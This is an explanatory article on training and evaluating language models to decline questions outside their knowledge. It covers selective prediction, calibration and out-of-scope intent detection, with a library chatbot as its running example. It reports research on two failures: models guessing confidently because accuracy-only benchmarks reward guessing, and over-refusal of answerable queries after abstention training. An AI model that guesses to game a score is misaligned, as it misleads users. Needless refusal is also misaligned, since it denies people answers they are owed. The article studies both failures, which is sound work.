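# Training models to recognize queries that fall outside their knowledge base

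## What does it mean for a query to fall outside a system's knowledge?

A question-answering system takes questions in ordinary language and answers them by drawing on a limited body of material, its knowledge base. Users rarely know the limits of this material, so some of their questions will fall outside it. These are called out-of-scope queries. A system that can't detect them answers anyway, often fluently but wrongly, so researchers train systems to recognize such queries and decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Declining to answer is usually called abstention.

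Patrons might ask the help assistant on a city library's website about opening hours, late fees and lost cards, and occasionally about the author of a novel. Which queries fall outside the assistant's knowledge depends on how the library built it, and there are three common designs.

The simplest knowledge base is a fixed list of supported requests. Staff write the list, and the program matches each message to the nearest entry. Hamilton Public Library's *About the Chatbot* describes one such assistant, which compares a patron's question with earlier questions and can return only answers that staff have written. For these systems, *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) defines out-of-scope queries as ones that users may reasonably make but that match none of the supported requests. In the paper's example of what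 can go wrong, a personal-finance assistant mistakes an out-of-scope message for a supported request and returns something unrelated instead of a fallback message.

An assistant can also answer from documents. A search step, called retrieval, finds the passages that best match the question, and a language model uses them to write a reply. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The University of Würzburg's *University Library launches AI chatbot for enquiry service* (2026) announces an assistant whose knowledge base is the library's own content and website.

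A language model can answer without any documents by using its weights. These are the internal numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. Whatever the model can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge.

A query can sit inside one of these knowledge bases and outside the others:

- "Book the small study room for Tuesday at four." The fixed list has an entry for room bookings. The library's documents explain who may book a room, but neither they nor the weights can make the booking.
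- "May I bring my dog into the reading room?" The house rules cover dogs. Nobody thought to put dogs on the list, and a model trained on general text has no record of this library's rule.
- "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" The weights of any recent model supply the answer, while the list and the house rules do not.

The question "Is there a copy on the shelf right now?" falls outside all three, because the answer is in the live catalogue. Library users ordinarily ask such questions, but the City of Kotka's *Artificial intelligence complements Kyyti libraries’ customer service* (2025) introduced to the public an assistant that could not yet check whether a book was available.

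Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach a language model to abstain after its initial training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as patrons' questions paired with the replies the library would like. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

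### How sharp the boundary is

If a system's knowledge is a fixed list, anyone can check whether it covers a query by reading the list. Documents are harder to check, because a passage may be on the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The paper applies this definition strictly. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

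Researchers cannot look up a fact in a model's weights, so they have to ask the model questions to test whether it knows the fact. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) bases its definition on such tests. Let *q* be one wording of a question, *a* its right answer, and P(*a* | *q*) the probability that the model assigns to *a* after reading *q*. For a chosen threshold ε above 0.5, the fact lies inside the model's knowledge boundary if P(*a* | *q*) > ε for at least one wording, and outside if P(*a* | *q*) < ε for every wording. Nobody can try every way of asking who wrote *Middlemarch*, so a fact that seems to be missing may only need a better wording. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, therefore separates the knowledge that a model's weights contain from the smaller part that testers can confirm with the wordings they tried.

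### Why a question may have no answer

Six reasons come up again and again, and they do not all put a query outside the knowledge base.

| Reason | A patron's question | Outside the knowledge base? |
|---|---|---|
| The passage omits the answer | "Are you open on Christmas Eve?", when the page lists only ordinary weeks | Yes, for that page |
| The model never learned it | "Who ran the Riverside branch in 1931?", when the only record is a paper archive | Yes, for the weights |
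| Nobody knows it | "Which novel will people borrow most in 2040?" | Yes, for any knowledge base |
| The question omits a needed detail | "How long can I keep it?", when books and films have different loan periods | Borderline |
| The premise is false | "Why did you stop lending toys?", when the library never lent any | Borderline |
| The answer has changed since training | "What is the fine for a late book?", after the library abolished fines | Borderline |

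In the borderline cases, the knowledge base does hold something relevant, but the question is incomplete. A library's rules on loan periods may be complete, but if a patron asks how long "it" can be borrowed, the best reply is to ask what "it" is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for abstention, includes a higher-stakes case in which a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Veterinary knowledge can't supply the missing weight. Questions can also be incomplete in less obvious ways. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) distinguishes questions that lack a component, questions with an ambiguous word or name, and questions whose meaning is clear in general but shifts with the point of view or level of detail.

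A system should correct a false premise, but it can do so only if it has the fact that contradicts the premise. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a question about why John stopped attending meetings, with a context in which he has never attended any. If the context had not mentioned John's attendance, the question would have been out of scope.

Changed answers are probably the most misleading of the six. If a new branch opened after training, the weights contain nothing about it, as with any other fact the model never learned. If the library abolished its fines after training, the weights may still contain the old fine, with nothing to mark it as out of date. Giving the model an up-to-date document removes the problem, which is one reason to add retrieval.

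Researchers classify these cases differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count all three borderline cases as reasons to abstain, and add questions that depend on personal opinion. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) group events after training, facts absent from the training data, facts unknown to anyone and missing context under missing information, and put invalid premises in a separate category. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses three grounds for abstention: information missing from the question, information missing from the context, and matters nobody can know. These differences matter because a model that handles one kind of question well may do badly on another, and a single score for "unanswerable questions" doesn't show which kinds it covers.

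Whether a question is labeled "unanswerable" depends on the source supplied with it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examined 450 real Google searches for which annotators had found no answer in the supplied Wikipedia article. About half were sound questions, but no single paragraph of the article answered them. Another 38% were too vague or ill-formed to have one answer, and 3% rested on a false premise. In the remaining 8%, the article contained the answer and the annotators had missed it. When a simple factual question came with the wrong article, Asai and Choi could usually find the answer elsewhere, most often on a web page outside Wikipedia. A system trained on such labels therefore learns whether a particular document answers a question, and it also learns some of the annotators' mistakes.

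### Unanswerable questions and wrong answers

Whether a source contains the answer to a query does not determine whether the model will answer correctly. Suppose the library's fees page lists a charge of 20 cents a day for adults and none for children, and the assistant tells a parent that a child owes 20 cents. The question was answerable, but the assistant misread the page. Now suppose a patron asks whether the Riverside branch opens on Sundays, the page does not mention Sundays, and the assistant answers "no". If the branch is closed on Sundays, the answer is correct even though nothing on the page supports it.

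Joren and colleagues tested 2024 models on questions paired with sufficient or insufficient context. They used a language model to label the pairs, after checking that its labels matched human ones 93% of the time on 115 difficult examples. The strongest models still answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Some of these answers may have been guesses, since a yes-or-no question can be guessed correctly half the time. In other cases, the context supplied part of a chain of facts and the model supplied the rest from what it had learned in training. Joren and colleagues believe the models had mostly learned the answers in training, although some correct answers remained after they set aside every question that a model could answer without documents. Models also often failed when the context was sufficient, usually by giving a wrong answer rather than abstaining.

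A detector can predict either answerability, meaning whether the source contains enough information to answer the question, or whether the model will answer correctly. Answerability depends only on the question and the source, while correctness also depends on the model. An assistant that used answerability alone to decide when to respond would withhold many correct answers when its documents were insufficient and still make mistakes when they were sufficient. For a model working from its weights alone, the two targets are nearly the same, because the only practical way to test whether the weights contain an answer is to see whether the model produces it.

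Over-refusal means abstaining on a query that the system could have answered correctly. For example, an assistant over-refuses when a patron asks for the closing time and it replies "I don't know", even though the time is on the home page. Training a model to abstain carries this risk because an assistant that declines every question never gives a wrong answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that fine-tuning on examples of abstention improves abstention but can also make models decline too much. Evaluating abstention therefore requires counting needless refusals as well as correct ones.

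### Declining for lack of knowledge and refusing on safety grounds

Assistants also turn down requests that they could fulfil. If a patron asks for a librarian's home telephone number, the assistant should withhold it even if the staff directory contains it. Von Recum and colleagues call these "should not" refusals, as opposed to "cannot" refusals. The categories overlap, as when someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image that its rules would forbid anyway. Wen and colleagues count both kinds as abstention. In their scheme, a system abstains fully if any of three scores is zero: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. From here on, "abstention" means only declining because the system lacks an answer.

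Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety look alike from outside. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares them inside the model, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had a prompt about something fictional or unsupported, a request for something sensitive, and a harmless, answerable twin of each. The researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, and averaged the change from answerable twin to refused prompt, separately for knowledge and safety. The two average changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A classifier trained on the safety prompts sorted the knowledge prompts with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on the knowledge prompts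 sorted the safety prompts with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, compared possible problems in mathematics and code with impossible ones, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. The direction that separated the two had almost no overlap with the direction for safety refusal (average cosine 0.087).

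The results conflict less than they seem to. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six of their models refused, so their directions include the act of refusing. Du and Hu's models mostly answered, and in the samples they checked, none of the impossible problems drew a plain refusal. Du and Hu also filtered out variation that the answerable prompts had in common, and without that step the average cosine rises to 0.24. The comparison is loose because an undefined cotangent breaks a rule, which is not quite the same as a gap in knowledge. Still, the most likely interpretation is that registering a problem and declining to answer are separate steps, and that safety refusal has more in common with declining. If so, a library assistant that refuses more often after safety training may not have become any better at recognizing questions its documents can't answer.

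### What has a detector learned when it passes its test?

Suppose the library's supplier collects a thousand questions, each with the page that answers it, and deletes the answering sentence from half of the pages. After fine-tuning, the assistant declines nearly every time the sentence is gone, even on pages that were not in the training set. It may have learned to look for the answer and decline when there is none, or it may have learned that pages with a sentence cut out are short and read abruptly. The second pattern won't help it decline when a patron asks about Christmas Eve and the page is intact but doesn't contain the answer.

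Asai and Choi trained a classifier on Google searches and showed it only the question, so it could not check whether the article contained the answer. It still told answerable from unanswerable questions with 73% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label and 82.5% for a full question-answering model. Some of its success came from questions too vague for any article to answer, which is reasonable, but some came from phrases such as "which of the following".

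A detector can score well on a test by responding either to the absence of the information or to some feature that happened to accompany that absence in the examples. The two kinds of detector behave differently when a query about missing information lacks that feature. This can happen with real patrons' queries, which do not come from the procedure that made the training set.

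## How does a system choose between answering and declining?

A detector usually outputs a number, such as an estimated chance that the assistant's answer is right. Someone must set a threshold for that number, and the assistant answers queries that score above it and declines the rest. This approach, called selective prediction, is much older than language models. C. K. Chow wrote about it in 1957 for machines that recognize printed characters, and in 1970 he analyzed how errors trade off against rejections.

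### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system as a pair of functions. One, *f*, produces an answer to a query *x*. The other, *g*, is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it declines. Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

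coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

E stands for the average over all queries, *y* is the right answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose patrons send the library's assistant 100 questions, and it would get 70 right if it answered them all. Staff sort the questions by the assistant's confidence and find that it gets 54 of the top 60 right. If they set the threshold just below the 60th question, coverage is 60/100, or 60%, and selective risk is 6/60, or 10%. With no threshold, coverage would be 100% and selective risk would be 30%. However, the threshold also withholds 40 answers, 16 of which would have been right.

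Staff could also start from the error rate they will accept and look for the threshold that delivers it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) does this with a classifier that is already trained. The procedure sorts labeled examples by confidence and searches for a threshold, computing at each step an upper bound on the true error rate above it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the classifier was right about 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of at most 1%, the system answered for 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

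Geifman and El-Yaniv used the classifier's largest softmax output as its confidence score. Softmax is the last step in many neural networks, and it turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers may be poor estimates of probability, but Geifman and El-Yaniv only needed them to rank the examples sensibly. Their guarantee assumes that future queries come from the same source as the labeled examples, which is a strong assumption for queries from library patrons.

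A system that guarantees zero errors may have to decline every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for some data, this happens even with simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary.

### What a wrong answer costs

To choose a threshold, it helps to put a price on mistakes. Say a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

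*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is above zero, and so better than declining, exactly when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the assistant should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With *k* = 3 the threshold is 0.75, and with *k* = 9 it is 0.9. Chow's reject rule has the same form, answering only if the chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. As El-Yaniv and Wiener point out, Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were fully known. Nobody knows them for a language model, so in practice the system has to estimate *p*.

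In the library example, 16 of the 40 withheld answers (40%) were right. Giving all 40 would add 16 points and subtract 24*k*, which would raise the score only if *k* is below 2/3, equivalent to a threshold of 0.4. At *k* = 3, answering everything scores 70 − 90 = −20, while answering the top 60 scores 54 − 18 = 36.

The value of *k* is often hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is unclear how bad a needless handover is compared with a mistake. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses the cost-based approach alongside one that caps selective risk and maximizes coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the reverse, which sets a minimum coverage and minimizes risk. A library whose staff can take over only a fifth of the questions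 would probably choose this last approach, with minimum coverage set at 80%.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models set *k* to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models keep giving confident wrong answers. They expect some errors from the initial training on text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this initial training. Their argument about *k* is meant to explain why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know".

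Kalai and colleagues argue that grading encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers use these scores to choose and tune their models. The researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate it below an answer containing factual errors.

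The paper's 2026 successor in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reports how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column, calculated from the others, is the score per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
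| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When prompted never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined more often, and there is no sign that it had less knowledge.

The same paper tried a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. That is a good tradeoff for most users, but it would lower the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

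Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the scoring rule in the prompt, rather than have researchers create another hallucination test. For instance, the prompt could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and that a mistake loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent rule that gives 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

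Some tests encourage guessing more than others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that even a random guess beats declining on multiple-choice questions, whereas guessing on open questions helps only if the model has some information about the answer, so the argument that tests reward guessing still holds, but more narrowly.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found further problems with this remedy. Moon tested whether models follow a scoring rule once they have been told it, using 12 versions of openly available models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without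 it.

A model that follows the rule should never answer a question at a strict threshold after declining it at a lenient one, if its estimate of being right stays the same. The models made this kind of inconsistent choice on 1% to 40% of the questions, depending on the version. Moon also gave models the probability directly, for example by telling a model that its candidate answer had a 70% chance of being right. On a measure where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.037.

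Fine-tuning only partly helped. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training with four thresholds, it correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But in both cases, adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" made the model answer more than 90% of questions at 0.75, so whatever it had learned about declining depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

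These results are consistent with the claim that accuracy-only tests reward guessing, but they suggest that announcing a penalty is not enough to make models of this size adjust to it. Larger models seem to do somewhat better. The four in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though at penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored below what they would have earned by always abstaining. Telling GPT-5 the rule at *k* = 1 raised its score per question from 0.05 to 0.18, but given Moon's result, it is hard to say how much of that gain came from the penalty and how much from the mere mention of abstaining. Moon reports that *I-CALM* (2026), which also leaves the model's weights unchanged, found that a stated reward for abstaining changed decisions far more than a stated penalty for errors did.

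The *Nature* paper acknowledges that, in practice, users rarely say how confident they want the system to be. A patron asking about late fees won't mention a 75% confidence threshold, so the library has to choose one and decide where to apply it.

### Where the confidence score comes from

If the library applies the threshold outside the model, it needs a score to compare with it. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns each one a probability, so the simplest score is the probability of the answer's tokens. Another option is to ask the model how confident it is and use the figure it states. A third is to put the question several times and measure how often the most common answer comes up. (Researchers can also train a probe to read a score from the model's activations.)

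In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared these scores on three models and four sets of questions. For each score, they used a separate set of labeled questions to find the threshold that led to the fewest bad decisions, meaning either withholding a right answer or giving a wrong one. The table shows how often ChatGPT at the time chose correctly between answering and declining.

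| Score | General knowledge (MMLU) | Linked facts (Knowledge Crosswords) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Propaganda techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 71.5% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
| Stated confidence | 69.0% | 60.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| Agreement across samples | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.8% | 44.0% |

Agreement between samples did better on three of the four sets and much worse on the last. A plausible reason for the poor result is that a model can make the same mistake every time, so its samples agree on a wrong answer. Agreement also takes more compute, since the system has to generate several answers for every one it gives.

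Accuracy figures make stated confidence look like a better basis for declining than it is. On MMLU, ChatGPT got 69.4% of the questions it answered right, and its right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 38.5% of all the questions, so it must have answered about 99% of them. Its F1 score for abstention, which combines the share of its abstentions that were justified with the share of its errors they caught, was 0.006 out of 1. Its stated confidence gave the threshold almost no basis for separating questions to answer from questions to decline.

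Moon's models had a similar problem two years later, with their stated confidence bunched near the top of the scale. They also didn't act on it consistently, answering only about 6 percentage points more often when it was above the threshold than when it was below.

Moon's preferred score was P(True). The model is shown its own answer in a new conversation and asked whether it is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to the option "true". On average, P(True) identified wrong answers somewhat better than the models' own decisions to abstain. But the advantage varied widely between models and changed with the grading method, so it isn't safe to conclude that P(True) is the best score in general.

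### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

A confidence score can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. It ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Brier loss is the average of (*s* − *y*)², where *s* is the score and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor ranking can raise it.

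In the library example, the assistant would get 70 of the 100 questions right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the textbook threshold for answering is a confidence of 0.75. An overconfident assistant might assign 0.98 to all its right answers and 0.90 to all its wrong ones. Its ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but every answer clears the threshold and it scores −20. With a threshold of 0.94, it would give only the 70 right answers and score 70.

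A hypothetical uniform assistant gives every answer a score of 0.70. It is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of its answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5. Because all its scores are the same, it can only answer everything, for −20 points, or nothing, for 0. If it assigned scores at random instead, a higher threshold would reduce the number of answers, but about 30% of those it gave would still be wrong. No threshold helps, because the score carries no information about which answers are wrong. Yet the uniform assistant has the better Brier loss, 0.21 against 0.24.

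One model in Moon's experiments behaved much like the overconfident assistant. With raw P(True) and a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 3 7B scored −0.887 points per question, where always declining would score 0. Moon then recalibrated P(True), using labeled questions to map each score to the share of answers that were right. This kind of mapping can merge neighboring scores but never reverses their order. The result rose to −0.042 with 100 labeled questions, +0.023 with 200, and +0.036 with 2,540. Most of the loss had therefore come from where the threshold fell on the scale. The small final gain suggests that P(True) did not rank the answers very well either.

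Moon produced a counterpart to the uniform assistant by fine-tuning the same model to state better-calibrated confidence. Two of the three resulting versions gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers. Their Brier loss was much better than that of the original model, which had stated close to maximum confidence for almost every answer. But their AUROC was 0.29 below that of the recalibrated P(True) they were meant to reproduce, and with a threshold of 0.75 they declined every question.

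Later training can also worsen calibration without changing the ranking. In all four model families Moon studied, training on human or automated preferences between answers made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by about 9 percentage points, with almost no change in accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single fitted number before the softmax step, removed nearly all of this increase. A library that switches to a newer version of the same model should therefore set its threshold again, even if the new version is just as accurate.

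A model can be perfectly calibrated without giving a single correct answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes one that gets every question wrong and assigns 0% confidence to each answer.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Recalibration uses labeled questions, which rarely cover everything that users will ask. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied the consequences with BERT, a small language model by today's standards. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and a second dataset, used neither to train the model nor to set the threshold. They repeated the test with five such datasets, which drew on news articles, web snippets and other material.

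With the softmax probability as the score, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions while staying 80% accurate. But answers with a score of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and only 45% on the unfamiliar data, so any single threshold was too strict for the familiar questions or too lenient for the unfamiliar ones.

Kamath and colleagues added a calibrator, a small separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. Its inputs were the five highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained and tuned it on 2,000 SQuAD questions and 2,000 from another dataset, which was not the unfamiliar one used in the test. Averaged over all 20 pairings of datasets, coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56.1%. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%, and adding the extra questions to BERT's own training, with no calibrator,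 reached 51.8%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have reached 74.9%, so the calibrator achieved less than a third of the possible improvement.

Some of the gain depended on passage length, and coverage fell to 51.7% when the calibrator couldn't use it. Longer passages contain more candidate answers, which is a good reason for caution. But length also differs a lot between datasets, so the calibrator may partly have been recognizing which kind of dataset a question came from. That worked on the held-out test dataset, but a library's questions might lack such a clue.

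The problem persists, though models have changed greatly since 2020. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on PopQA questions sampled evenly from popular to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if it had declined them all. It also scored worse than the plain instruction to answer or say "I abstain". When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, but this did comparatively little harm. At a threshold of 0.5, it clearly beat the plain instruction. So the danger is probably greatest when staff calibrate on common questions and patrons then ask about obscure ones.

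A low confidence score also doesn't reliably show that a question is unanswerable. Kamath and colleagues tried using confidence to pick out the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, an extended version of the dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer. Even with the best possible threshold, the calibrator gave correct responses for 54.0% of the questions and the softmax score for 53.1%, hardly better than the 48.9% from always giving the most common response. Training BERT on SQuAD 2.0 didn't noticeably improve its selective prediction on the mixed datasets either. Wen and colleagues likewise observe that confidence is a poor measure of whether a query is answerable.

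The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble the answerable ones, and a model trained only on answerable questions gets every unanswerable one wrong. If a patron asks for the closing time on Christmas Eve and the page lists only ordinary closing times, such a model will return one of those times, quite possibly with a high score.

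## How are out-of-scope training examples made?

To train a system to decline out-of-scope queries, developers need examples of them, known as negatives. A library can list everything its assistant supports, but the queries outside that list are unlimited, so any set of negatives is a small sample chosen by its makers. If they choose questions about football and income tax, the assistant may learn to decline those but still mishandle an unsupported request that resembles the supported ones, such as extending an interlibrary loan.

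### Requests that match nothing on the list

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150, the usual test for assistants that support a fixed list of requests. It covers 150 types of request, known as intents, in ten areas such as banking, travel and cooking. Paid online crowd workers wrote 22,500 queries that each match one of the intents and 1,200 that match none.

The out-of-scope queries came from two sources. Some were mistakes, where a worker tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but the result fitted none of them. Workers wrote the others from prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, and each prompt contributed at most four queries to keep the set varied. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. The final set includes "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact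 labeled mom".

Larson and colleagues kept 1,000 of these queries for testing and compared three ways to catch them. The first adds a 151st class, "none of these", and trains the classifier on out-of-scope examples. The second labels a query out of scope when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The third uses two classifiers, one to separate in-scope from out-of-scope queries and another to classify the intent. The table shows the results for BERT. Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system caught.

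| Method | Negatives used in training | Accuracy on supported queries | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two classifiers, fewer supported examples | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two classifiers, Wikipedia sentences added | 250, plus 14,750 sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

BERT nearly always recognized a supported request, but even its best version missed two out-of-scope queries in five. Rasa, a platform for building chatbots, had the highest recall, catching 66% of out-of-scope queries. The proportion of out-of-scope training examples mattered as well as their number. When the researchers halved the supported examples and kept the same 100 out-of-scope ones, recall rose for all seven classifiers, though by less than a percentage point for two.

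Adding thousands of Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope training examples did not help BERT. These sentences are written so differently from requests to an assistant that a classifier can probably learn to reject them by style alone. That does not help it reject "create a contact labeled mom", which is out of scope but has the same style as an in-scope request.

Out-of-scope examples can also be too far from the assistant's subject. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and found that only four were related to banking, which makes them easy for a banking-only assistant to reject. To build a harder test, they took the 15 banking intents and withheld five that resembled the others. For example, the assistant supported questions about how much a bill was, but not about when it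 was due.

They then trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on five examples of each supported intent. It caught 97.0% of CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries but only 78.4% of the withheld ones, with the same accuracy on supported queries in both tests. Shared words did not fully explain the confusion, since a question about when to pay a water bill was still assigned to the bill-balance intent with a confidence of 0.84 when words such as "pay" and "bill" were hidden. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a newer kind of detector that tracks how a language model's internal features change from layer to layer.

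### Measuring distance from known requests

Some methods use no out-of-scope examples and model only the supported requests. They turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar queries get similar lists. They record where the embeddings of each intent's training queries lie and reject any new query whose embedding is far from all of them.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training queries vary little. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that it beat other methods by a wide margin on three datasets. Mahalanobis distance works poorly when each intent has only a few examples, because they give a bad estimate of the variation. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) proposes a corrected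 estimate for that case.

People can phrase the same request in very different ways, so Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, give each intent two centers. Each center *c* gets a radius

*r* = μ + λσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from *c* to its own training queries, and λ sets how generous the boundary is. The system accepts a query if it falls within the radius of at least one center.

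To test this, Xu and colleagues hid half of CLINC150's intents during training and treated them as out of scope. They measured out-of-scope F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of rejections that were right. A threshold on the softmax probability scored 63.7, the best earlier boundary method 90.1, and the new method 92.0. When they hid only a quarter of the intents, the new method still scored higher, with 87.1 against 86.0, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 87.4%. They also used some out-of-scope queries to choose λ, so their boundary still depends on which negatives someone selects.

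### Unrelated text and artificial outliers

Instead of collecting negatives for one application, developers can use text written for some other purpose. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tune a classifier to minimize the sum of two averages:

E[−log *f*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*)] + λ E[*H*(*U*; *f*(*x*′))]

The first average is over familiar examples *x*, and *f*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) is the probability the classifier gives the right class *y*. The second is over unrelated examples *x*′, and *H*(*U*; *f*(*x*′)) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution *U* and the classifier's output. This cross-entropy is smallest when every class gets the same probability. The classifier therefore learns to give the right class a high probability on familiar text and to spread probability evenly across the classes on other text. The weight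 λ was 1 for text.

For three text classifiers, the researchers used Wikipedia sentences as the unrelated examples and tested on outliers from other datasets. AUROC for telling outliers from familiar text rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for newsgroup posts, from 0.82 to 0.99 for questions sorted by type, and from 0.62 to 0.89 for movie reviews. Adding Wikipedia sentences gave poor results on CLINC150, probably because its negatives are short requests much like the supported ones, while the outliers in these tests came from different datasets altogether.

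When Hendrycks and colleagues trained an image classifier using pictures distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

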